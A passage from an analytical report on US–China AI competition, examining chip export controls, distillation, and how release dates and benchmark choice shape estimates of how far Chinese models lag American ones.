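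A simpler possible explanation is the size of GLM-5.5. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a training run that much larger could fall behind schedule even with enough chips and data.

Better evidence would come from comparing companies and looking inside the training process:

| Evidence | Expected if chips are the cause | Expected if distillation is the cause |
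|---|---|---|
| Stage that falls behind | Pretraining, which needs the most compute | Later training, which uses worked examples |
| Companies that slow down most | Those that rent abroad, such as Moonshot | Those that distilled most, wherever their chips are |
| When they slow down | Mainly after February 2027 | From autumn 2026 |
| Skills that suffer most | Those that improve with model size, such as broad knowledge | Those the campaigns targeted, such as programming and long tasks with tools |

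One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because it was getting less from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Moonshot returned to its usual pace without gaining any chips, a shortage of data would be a likelier cause of its earlier slowdown than a shortage of chips.

The two causes may be hard to separate completely because each makes the other worse. A company that gets less data from a teacher model has to generate more of its own, which takes chips, since this usually means having its models attempt many problems and keeping the successful attempts. If the company is short of chips, it has more reason to copy answers that somebody else has already paid to produce.

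## What do arguments from diffusion say about export controls?

Supporters and critics of American chip controls both cite evidence that Chinese developers match American models after about four to nine months. Supporters conclude that the lead is short and every month of it is worth defending, while critics conclude that the controls have failed. Matching times alone can't show which side is right, because both also rely on claims about chips, markets and the value of a lead.

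### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules on chip exports. The first six rows of the table follow the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and machines for making advanced chips |
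| Oct 2023 | BIS adds chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits, and covers Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| Dec 2024 | BIS restricts the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment |
| Jan 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and won't enforce it |
| Aug 2025 | BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the government |
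| Jan 2026 | BIS starts considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| Nov 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

Nvidia responded to the early limits with chips that fell just below them. Its A800 and H800 exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800. In 2023 BIS switched to total processing performance (TPP), which does not depend on the speed of the links between chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores but fast memory, a combination that suits running models better than training them.

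The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a TPP ceiling of 21,000 for chips sold to China, which admits the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000. The bureau previously refused such sales by default. Sellers must now show that they are not delaying any American order, and can send China at most half as many chips as they ship to American customers. The government also collects a 25% import tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether this is legal, since Congress has banned fees for export licences and the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

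The AI Diffusion Rule used "diffusion" in another sense, to mean the geographical spread of American chips and models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to steer that spread, giving trusted countries access and keeping advanced AI from hostile users. The United States and 18 partners needed no licences, most other countries faced limits on total computing power, and BIS would normally refuse sales to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also covered the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

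One reason for the AI Diffusion Rule was the growth of data centres near China. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS dropped enforcement that month, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

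That left renting largely open for another eighteen months. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that certain advanced chips now also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

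The rental rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over that service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now claims that a rule from 2023 already covered some rentals. Even under the new rule, Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have never been exported, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out.

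### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows that falling training costs have two effects. They let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and they let every developer get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The developer that spends most therefore tends to reach new capabilities first, even while older ones spread. A common argument against export controls, that cheaper training will soon let rivals afford whatever the leader can do today, accounts only for the access effect.

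Training has become cheaper very quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the price. Both examples imply that the cost fell by between two-thirds and three-quarters each year.

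To see the two effects together, suppose costs fall tenfold every two years, and every tenfold increase in what a developer can buy adds 10 points of performance. Three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million per training run, and a valuable new capability appears at 100 points.

| Year | Developer spending $1 billion | Developer spending $100 million | Developer spending $1 million | Cost of reaching 100 points |
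|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 60 | $10 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 | $1 billion |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 80 | $100 million |
| 6 | 120 | 110 | 90 | $10 million |
| 8 | 130 | 120 | 100 | $1 million |

The last column shows the access effect. The cost of the capability falls from $10 billion to $1 million over eight years, by which time even the smallest developer can afford it. The biggest spender's column shows the performance effect, reaching 130 points by the same year. The developer spending $100 million is always two years behind, however cheap training becomes.

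Suppose a government halves the second developer's computing power. The developer loses 3 points and reaches each level about seven months later than it otherwise would. The delay then stays the same unless the difference in computing power grows.

Real developers also enlarge their training runs. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest runs doubled every six months, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would increase effective computation roughly tenfold each year. At that pace, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would be about 14 months behind, and halving its computing power would add another 3.6 months.

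That is close to an estimate 80,000 Hours cites, that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, since America has roughly 16 times as much. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, as if Chinese developers had four times as many chips. Fourfold is half of a sixteenfold gap in the sense that two fourfold increases would close it. Half of 13 months is six and a half months, which the article gives as China's actual lag. This agreement doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, since published research and better engineering could also shorten the lag.

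The model has other limits. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods and can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, leading developers keep discoveries secret, which lengthens their lead, while open-weight releases and stolen parameters shorten it. Followers also catch up where better performance has stopped being useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task.

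### "Rivals catch up anyway"

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was among those who said the controls had failed. 80,000 Hours, which disagrees with him, reports that he also blamed them for costing Nvidia its Chinese market. (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.) The argument runs:

1. Chinese developers match American models within months, despite the controls.
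2. Without the controls, they would match them only slightly sooner.
3. The controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to build its own chip industry.
4. The controls therefore cost more than they are worth.

The record supports premise 1 for most abilities but not for exploit development, where no independent test had shown a Chinese model matching Claude Mythos Preview.

Premise 2 is much harder to establish, because nobody has observed how fast Chinese developers would move with free access to American chips. If free access had doubled their computing power, the rough tenfold rate above implies that they would be 3.6 months closer to the frontier. That is over half of their current lag, so the controls could be working even though the lag is short.

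American chips have also continued to reach China despite the controls. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. DeepSeek succeeded with the H800, an American chip that was legal to sell, so its success is weak evidence about what a good team could do without American chips.

Critics can reply that a control that would work with perfect enforcement may achieve little if companies can always relabel, smuggle or rent chips. The evidence on enforcement is mixed. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that are just under the export limits. The fall in server imports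 may therefore overstate how much computing power they lost.

The cost in sales (premise 3) depends on whether Nvidia has other buyers. Huang said in May 2025 that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. But while chips are scarce, losing share in China doesn't necessarily reduce Nvidia's total sales. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so somebody else would buy most of the chips that China can't. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose those sales.

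The other drawback is that controls may speed up China's own chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that they clearly have. Supporters of the controls point out that China adopted its national plan for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began, but the controls could still have accelerated that plan.

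China's AI chip industry is still small. 80,000 Hours reports that America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. These figures are reassuring for supporters of the controls in the short run, but they don't show that the controls will still help in ten years, when a stronger Chinese industry could have made them useless.

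### "Months matter when progress is fast"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended chip controls along these lines in January 2025, soon after R1 appeared. Anthropic developed the case in its May 2026 paper on what the competition might look like in 2028:

1. More computing power produces better models, and it helps developers find better methods too.
2. Tighter controls, together with action against distillation, would deprive Chinese developers of American computing power and model outputs.
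3. America could then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
4. AI is improving so fast that a lead of this length would bring large military, economic and diplomatic advantages.

The usual objection to premise 1 is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes chips, so it expects the advantage to compound as AI models do more of the research.

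Pilz and colleagues give this some support, noting that leading developers can hire more top researchers and have become less willing to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Compounding is a stronger claim, however, because a constant advantage in spending produced a constant lead in the worked example. For the lead to grow, the leader's advantage in chips or methods has to keep growing.

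On premise 2, the United States made it easier to sell H200s to China with its January 2026 rule and harder to rent chips abroad with its November rule. Smugglers have also found ways around the controls. One network, which moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months in premise 3, but we can estimate the gap in computing power that such a lead would require. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the leader needs ten times the follower's computing power for a 12-month lead and a hundred times for a 24-month lead. America's current sixteenfold advantage would give about 14 months if Chinese developers could copy nothing. A fiftyfold advantage, like the current one in chip production, would give about 20 months.

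Those figures make the range plausible only if export controls and safeguards against distillation both work almost perfectly. The figures also use old growth rates. The lead would be shorter if a country's computing power translates less directly into better models than the example assumes.

The value of the lead (premise 4) depends on how quickly models improve. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year on its index. At that rate, a 24-month lead would be worth 28 points, more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while a six-month lead would be worth only 7. Anthropic adds that a government could start using a new military or cyber capability within weeks.

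Critics can accept all this and still doubt that America would use the lead well, or that China would respond by cooperating instead of racing harder. Anthropic, as a competitor, would also gain commercially from the policy.

### "Adoption matters more than being first"

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, even if others invent it first. In his account, the United States overtook its rivals around 1900 because it put new machinery to use across many industries, although Germany led in some of the most advanced ones, such as chemicals. Applied to chip controls, the argument would run:

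1. A country gains most from AI when firms and agencies throughout its economy use it well.
2. This takes many years, much longer than rivals need to match a frontier model.
3. A lead of a few months at the frontier therefore brings little lasting national advantage.
4. Controls that only protect such a lead are therefore worth little.

Ding's historical work supports the first two premises, but the conclusion about export controls is a separate step, so someone could accept his history and still support the controls.

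Even Anthropic accepts much of premise 1. It lists domestic adoption as one of four areas of competition, and says China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. The disagreement is over whether controls affect adoption. Companies need chips to run models as well as train them, and a country where millions of people use AI all day needs a lot of chips. A shortage could therefore slow adoption even if Chinese models were as good as American ones.

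This reply implies that chips for running models matter more. If adoption decides who benefits, approving H20 sales was a larger concession than the chip's modest training performance suggests, because Nvidia designed it mainly for running models. For the same reason, a control aimed only at training would be less useful than it looks.

But firms also need trained staff, good data and managers willing to change how people work, so chips may not be what holds adoption back. Many tasks don't need the best model either. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases, where a better model would add little. A company could meet such needs with a small open-weight model on older hardware. Without an estimate of how much computing power Chinese firms want but can't get, we can't tell how much the controls slow them down.

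Premise 2 has clearer exceptions. An intelligence agency can start using a better hacking tool almost immediately, whereas factories may take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Pilz and colleagues also describe contests in which a small advantage brings a large reward, such as financial trading, where a slightly faster trader takes the profit. In those cases, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a short lead could grow into a long one before adoption catches up, which would undermine premise 3.

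### "Selling abroad secures lasting influence"

Huang wanted to sell China more Nvidia chips so that Chinese developers would keep using American technology. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports of American chips, models and software to allied countries. Their shared reasoning is roughly:

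1. Customers who build on American chips and models find it costly to switch.
2. If American companies don't supply them, Chinese companies will.
3. Selling widely therefore gives America lasting influence over how the world uses AI.
4. America should therefore restrict fewer sales, including, in Huang's view, sales to China.

The dispute is mostly about China. Anthropic also wants America to export its chips and models to the rest of the world, for much the same reasons.

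Pilz and colleagues offer some support for premise 1. An early leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because its models are built into products people already use or because its size makes it cheaper. But keeping customers is harder when their government wants them to switch. After the United States approved the H200 for export, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic industry. Earlier it had effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Huang could reply that the government wouldn't need to intervene if Chinese companies didn't want Nvidia's chips so much. But their preference gives America little lasting influence if the government can overrule it.

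Companies that depend on American chips also don't necessarily depend on American models. They can run open-weight Chinese models on Nvidia hardware, and Chinese models are already popular abroad, including in the United States. Selling chips could therefore help Chinese developers win customers.

Premise 2 assumes that Chinese companies have chips to sell. At the moment they can't meet demand at home, so they have few to export. Anthropic uses this shortage to argue against selling American chips to China. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, American chips meet part of China's domestic demand, which frees Huawei and Alibaba to build cheap data centres in poorer countries. Selling to China would then weaken America's influence elsewhere. In the longer run, however, refusing to sell could weaken that influence if losing access to Nvidia led Chinese chipmakers to grow large enough to supply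 both China and other countries.

Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If so, selling China more chips makes sense only if the influence gained outweighs the time those chips save Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours sees a contradiction between his concern about the lead and his support for more chip exports. The two positions are consistent if he thinks that most of the extra sales would go to other countries, or that less advanced chips would save China very little time.

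80,000 Hours also points out the two men's financial interests. Huang ran the company that would make the sales, and The New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position. These interests are a good reason to check the men's claims, but don't make them false.

### How a large jump changes each argument

Each argument depends on a factual claim that a jump such as that of Mythos Preview could make more or less likely.

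| Argument | Factual claim it depends on | Effect of a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals catch up anyway | Controls add little to matching times | Weakens it if matching the jump takes many chips, and strengthens it if rivals match the jump quickly with few |
| Months matter | More chips produce a longer lead, and the leader is far enough ahead for the extra time to matter | Makes each month more valuable, but supports the link to chips only if computing power caused the jump |
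| Adoption matters more | Adoption takes much longer than matching | Weakens it for abilities that governments can use at once, and changes little for the wider economy |
| Sales secure influence | Customers stay with American suppliers when they have alternatives | Strengthens it if foreign customers can buy the new model, and weakens it if they can't |

The cause of the jump matters most for the first two arguments. DeepSeek matched o1-preview, the product of a new training method, in about four months despite the controls. Open-weight models took 16 to 21 months to match GPT-4, whose advance came from scale. This suggests that chip controls are more useful against jumps that depend on scale. The evidence is weak, though, because the first to match GPT-4 with an open-weight model may have been Meta, an American company that took well over a year even though the controls didn't limit its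 chip purchases.

Mythos Preview probably combined a larger model with new research, so it doesn't fit neatly into either case. Critics of the controls will have a strong example if Chinese developers match its skill at exploitation through better training data alone, and supporters will have one if those developers match it only after obtaining many more chips.

A delay also matters more after a large jump. If export controls add two months to the time a follower takes to match each new record, they keep it 2 points behind for two extra months after a typical step of 2 points, but 6 points behind for the same period after a jump of 6. Supporters could therefore be right that the controls are valuable after a large jump, even if critics are right that they add only a few weeks or months.

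## How does the date of a release change what those arguments conclude?

Public judgments of the American lead have changed with recent releases. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a headline said the lead was gone. Four months later, about two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, another article warned that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. Both sides of the export-control debate cite such judgments as evidence, so it matters how much each one depends on when it was made.

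### Verdicts from January 2025 to November 2026

DeepSeek's R1 shook stock markets in January 2025, and in May Jensen Huang called the chip controls a failure. But R1 arrived about when OpenAI should have expected a rival. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI later revealed that the company had told senior American officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025). By Epoch AI's scores, R1 matched o1-preview 4.3 months after that model's release.

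Official evaluations were steadier than the headlines. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, and it reached the same conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking that November. On 1 May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Others disagreed. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 said the performance gap had effectively closed, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*

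Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* contrasted it with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month US lead and suggested that this lead had collapsed. On the same day, CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it found similar to GPT-5.2, by then seven months old. CAISI had finished that work on 8 July, so the assessment did not cover Kimi K3, by then the best Chinese model.

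In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argued that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Conventional wisdom had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind, he wrote, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

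The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. K3 had not become worse. A ranking also shows how many models are ahead but not how far ahead they are, so a company that releases three slightly better models pushes a rival down three places.

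In late November, Ahmed reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. We can't compare that 18-point gap with July's because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. K3 had scored 60 in August, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), 13 points more than its improved successor, K3.1 Pro, scored in November. Ahmed's nine-month figure was also a forecast of what could happen if distillation became harder. In early December, Raschka measured a three-month lag for K3.1 Pro.

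| Date | Verdict | Latest major releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Chip controls have failed (Huang) | OpenAI's o3, from April (R1 was four months old) |
| 1 May 2026 | China is about eight months behind (CAISI) | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from April |
| 17 Jul 2026 | China has "erased" the lead (Axios) | Kimi K3, one day old |
| Jul 2026 | The gap is "a matter of weeks" (Fedasiuk) | Kimi K3 |
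| Mid-Sep 2026 | K3 has fallen from third to ninth (The Korea Times) | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, about two weeks old |
| Late Nov 2026 | China could fall nine months behind (Ahmed) | Claude Fable 5.2, about two weeks old |

The July and November figures can't belong to the same measure, because a calendar lag grows by at most one day per day. Even if Chinese developers had released nothing after K3, a six-week lag in mid-July could have grown to only about six months by late November.

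Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the swings occur because many people are still living in the "DeepSeek shock" and overreact to selective evidence that confirms their fears. Evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people kept announcing that China was catching up. But even an observer who didn't overreact would get different answers depending on the date.

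### The replies to Fedasiuk

"A matter of weeks" was accurate on the Artificial Analysis index, where *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or five to seven weeks. On Epoch's index (ECI), however, a preliminary score of 155.5 put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

The two indexes emphasize different skills. Agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at both. On FrontierMath, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The benchmarks Moonshot reported were similarly skewed. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but 24 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity.

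Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought K3 matched "the best public models from Q1 2026" in agentic programming, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Those models were three and a half to six and a half months old. Ball works for a competitor, but his estimate agrees with that from Epoch's index.

He also accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, went further and said K3 proved that Chinese capabilities were real. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire pointed out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. That suggests Moonshot trained it on some of Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

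Fedasiuk's broader argument doesn't depend on a gap of only weeks. fasterplease quotes him in *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!* as saying the race has reached "a sort of equilibrium", in which Chinese labs copy frontier capabilities and release them openly within months. He concludes that Washington should pay attention to what determines who can serve AI to the world, such as memory chips, data centres and reliable electricity. Most of the replies dispute his estimate of the gap but not this conclusion.

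### The gap depends on the day

The capability gap shrinks when the follower releases a better model and widens when the leader does. It is therefore smallest just before the leader's next release and largest just after it.

In CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single release more than doubled the gap between V4 Pro and the best American model in the table. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight days before CAISI published its results. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. Without GPT-5.5, the best American model in the table would have been Claude Opus 4.6, whose odds were only three times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.4, which CAISI left out of the table, might have fallen between the two.

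Timing also affects how to interpret the fall in CAISI's reading from eight months to about six. The reading is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model equals, so it rises every day until a better Chinese model appears. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out and just over ten months old on 15 June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and the reading dropped to about six months because GLM-5.2 equalled the newer GPT-5.2.

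The same method could therefore have given a gap of anywhere from six to ten months within eight weeks. Most people compared the two release days, which is fairer than comparing arbitrary dates but leaves only two observations, and CAISI had changed its tests between them. CAISI's eight-month estimate in May was also based on the usual distance between the American and Chinese frontiers on its chart, whereas the later six-month figure is only the time between two releases.

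Fitting trend lines removes much of the effect of individual release dates. scaling01 fitted one to each country's best models and measured how far apart in time the lines were.

| Index | Lag on K3's release day | Lag between the trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

K3's release date made China look about 1.4 months closer on the first index and 0.8 months closer on the second. The choice of index mattered more, since the two trend estimates differ by over three months. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. A smooth trend hides any real change of pace, so this method would understate K3's importance if K3 marked the start of one.

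### Chip controls act late

A new model depends on the chips its developer had while building it, many of which the developer obtained a year or more earlier. A control can therefore take a long time to have a visible effect.

Suppose a ban on chip sales takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer owns 100,000 chips and had planned to add 50,000 every six months. For each model, it uses all the chips it owns when work starts, and it releases the model nine months later. The last column uses the earlier rough estimate that a tenfold shortage of computing power delays a follower by 12 months.

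| Work begins | Chips without the ban | Chips with the ban | Model due | Delay from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2027 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Oct 2027 | none |
| Jul 2027 | 150,000 | 100,000 | Apr 2028 | 2.1 months |
| Jan 2028 | 200,000 | 100,000 | Oct 2028 | 3.6 months |
| Jul 2028 | 250,000 | 100,000 | Apr 2029 | 4.8 months |

The ban works perfectly in this example, but nobody could see its effect until April 2028, fifteen months after it began. Anyone who judged it by the October 2027 model would conclude that it had failed. The delay then grows because the developer falls further short of its original plan.

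R1 is a real example of this problem. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China only until October 2023. R1's success in January 2025 was therefore much stronger evidence about the loose rules of 2022 than about the stricter rules that replaced them.

Nvidia's H20 shows that the date of a policy can also differ from the date of a shortage. The Commerce Department banned sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. But Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Any shortage therefore lasted beyond the American ban. On the nine-month timetable, it would have begun affecting new models in early 2026. Since the H20 was mainly used to run models, the shortage may have limited how many customers Chinese companies could serve while having little effect on their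 models' scores.

Limits on renting chips can take effect sooner than limits on buying them, because a data centre can end a rental contract on a given day, while purchased chips keep working for years. The November rule's grace period ends on 17 February 2027, so on the same timetable, the first models begun after that date would be released around November 2027. A developer that lost its rented capacity halfway through a training run could face a delayed release before then.

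### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. Suppose a follower always stays six months behind the leader. If the frontier rises by 8 ECI points a year, the gap is 4 points. If the pace then doubles to 16 points a year, the gap widens to 6 points after three months and 8 points after six, then stays at 8.

By Epoch's rough conversion, five points equal one doubling of the time horizon. The leader's model can therefore complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the follower's can when the gap is 4 points, and about three times as long when it is 8 points, even though the follower is six months behind in both cases.

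The example is close to what Epoch found in 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. This weakens the argument in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that denying China chips can't maintain the American lead. As evidence, the paper says the lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls.

A lead of 12 to 14 months equalled 8 to 9 points at the old pace, while a lead of two to three months equals about 2.5 to 4 points at the new one, so the capability gap shrank proportionally less than the time gap. Two to three months is also at the low end of the estimates for 2026. Epoch's average gap between closed and open-weight models early that year was 8 points, almost the same as the old lead. The comparison is rough because the older estimate may have used a different measure, but the lag may have fallen a great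 deal while the capability gap hardly changed.

### Models held back from release

Comparisons of released models understate the leader's advantage when it has a better model that it hasn't released. When R1 came out in January 2025, it matched o1-preview, which was 6.9 points below OpenAI's best released model, o1, on Epoch's scores. OpenAI had announced o3's results a month earlier but did not release the model until April. Because o3 was 11.3 points above o1-preview, more than a third of OpenAI's lead came from a model that customers could not yet use.

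Claude Mythos Preview raised the same problem. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though it may not have been the final version. CAISI left Mythos Preview out of its May chart because the chart included only publicly released models, but in July it included the model in the table of results for GLM-5.2.

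Including a hidden model widens the gap in points, but it usually changes the lag only if we also count from the start of internal use. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi accepts a case for a lag of four to seven months only if one ignores the Mythos models and uses public release dates.

A forecast of the matching time does take the hidden model into account. scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027 if their trend continued. That would be 11 months after the announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The trend could easily change before then, but the forecast estimates how long Chinese models will take to catch up, which is probably what many readers of "five months behind" want to know.

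The same post expresses a suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished models when K3 came out, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. According to the post, nobody would have talked about China catching up if Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had been released by then. Fable 5.1 came out 47 days after K3, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Those dates fit the suspicion, but they don't prove that either model was ready in July.

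Chinese developers hold models back too. Moonshot chose not to release a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with stronger cybersecurity skills. The difference between the two sides' delays distorts the measured lag. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the true lag.

### Which arguments survive

The claim that Chinese developers match most American advances within months still holds after all of these corrections, but the stronger claim that they are only weeks behind does not, because it relies on one index and on the days around one release.

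It is much harder to conclude from either claim that chip controls have failed. A week before K3's release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took K3 as a sign of the limits of chip controls. One model can't show whether the controls work, especially if its developer built it with chips obtained under earlier rules.

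Supporters can't use this defence forever, though. The first controls were 45 months old when K3 came out, long enough for a chip shortage to show. If the controls had little effect, the most likely reason is that Chinese companies found other sources of chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made this point after K3's release, noting that these companies could easily rent chips abroad. This supports stricter controls, but supporters who argue this way also concede that the existing ones had gaps.

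Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), critics of export controls, argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. This claim hardly depends on timing, and the record supports it. But the controls could be worthwhile even if they only delay the spread. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which is also critical of the controls, observes that the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it.

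The argument that months matter becomes stronger when progress accelerates, since the same lead is then worth more. But its supporters can't cite November's 18-point gap as proof that the controls work, because it came just after an American release and a change in the index, when the new limits on renting had barely begun.

The release date matters least to the argument about adoption, because adoption takes years and a few weeks make little difference. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a related reason not to judge controls by the best model alone. Even American companies used only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models, so a country with much less can still build a competitive one. But it then lacks the capacity to deploy AI widely and try many approaches. Controls can therefore be working even when that country's best model matches an American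 one.

The argument that sales secure influence should be judged by the visible gap, because customers can choose only among released models. A better unreleased model at OpenAI was of no use to them in July, when they could get K3 for 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot was about to let them run it on their own computers.

### What a fair test would need

For a fair test, the testers should decide beforehand which tasks to use, how close two scores must be to count as equal, which models to include and which release date starts the clock. They should then report the average lag and the average gap over whole release cycles. CAISI's published results don't yet meet this standard, because CAISI replaced some tests between May and July and based its overall cyber score for K3 on a single benchmark. When tests become too easy, the testers can add harder ones, but they need to run the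 older models on them too.

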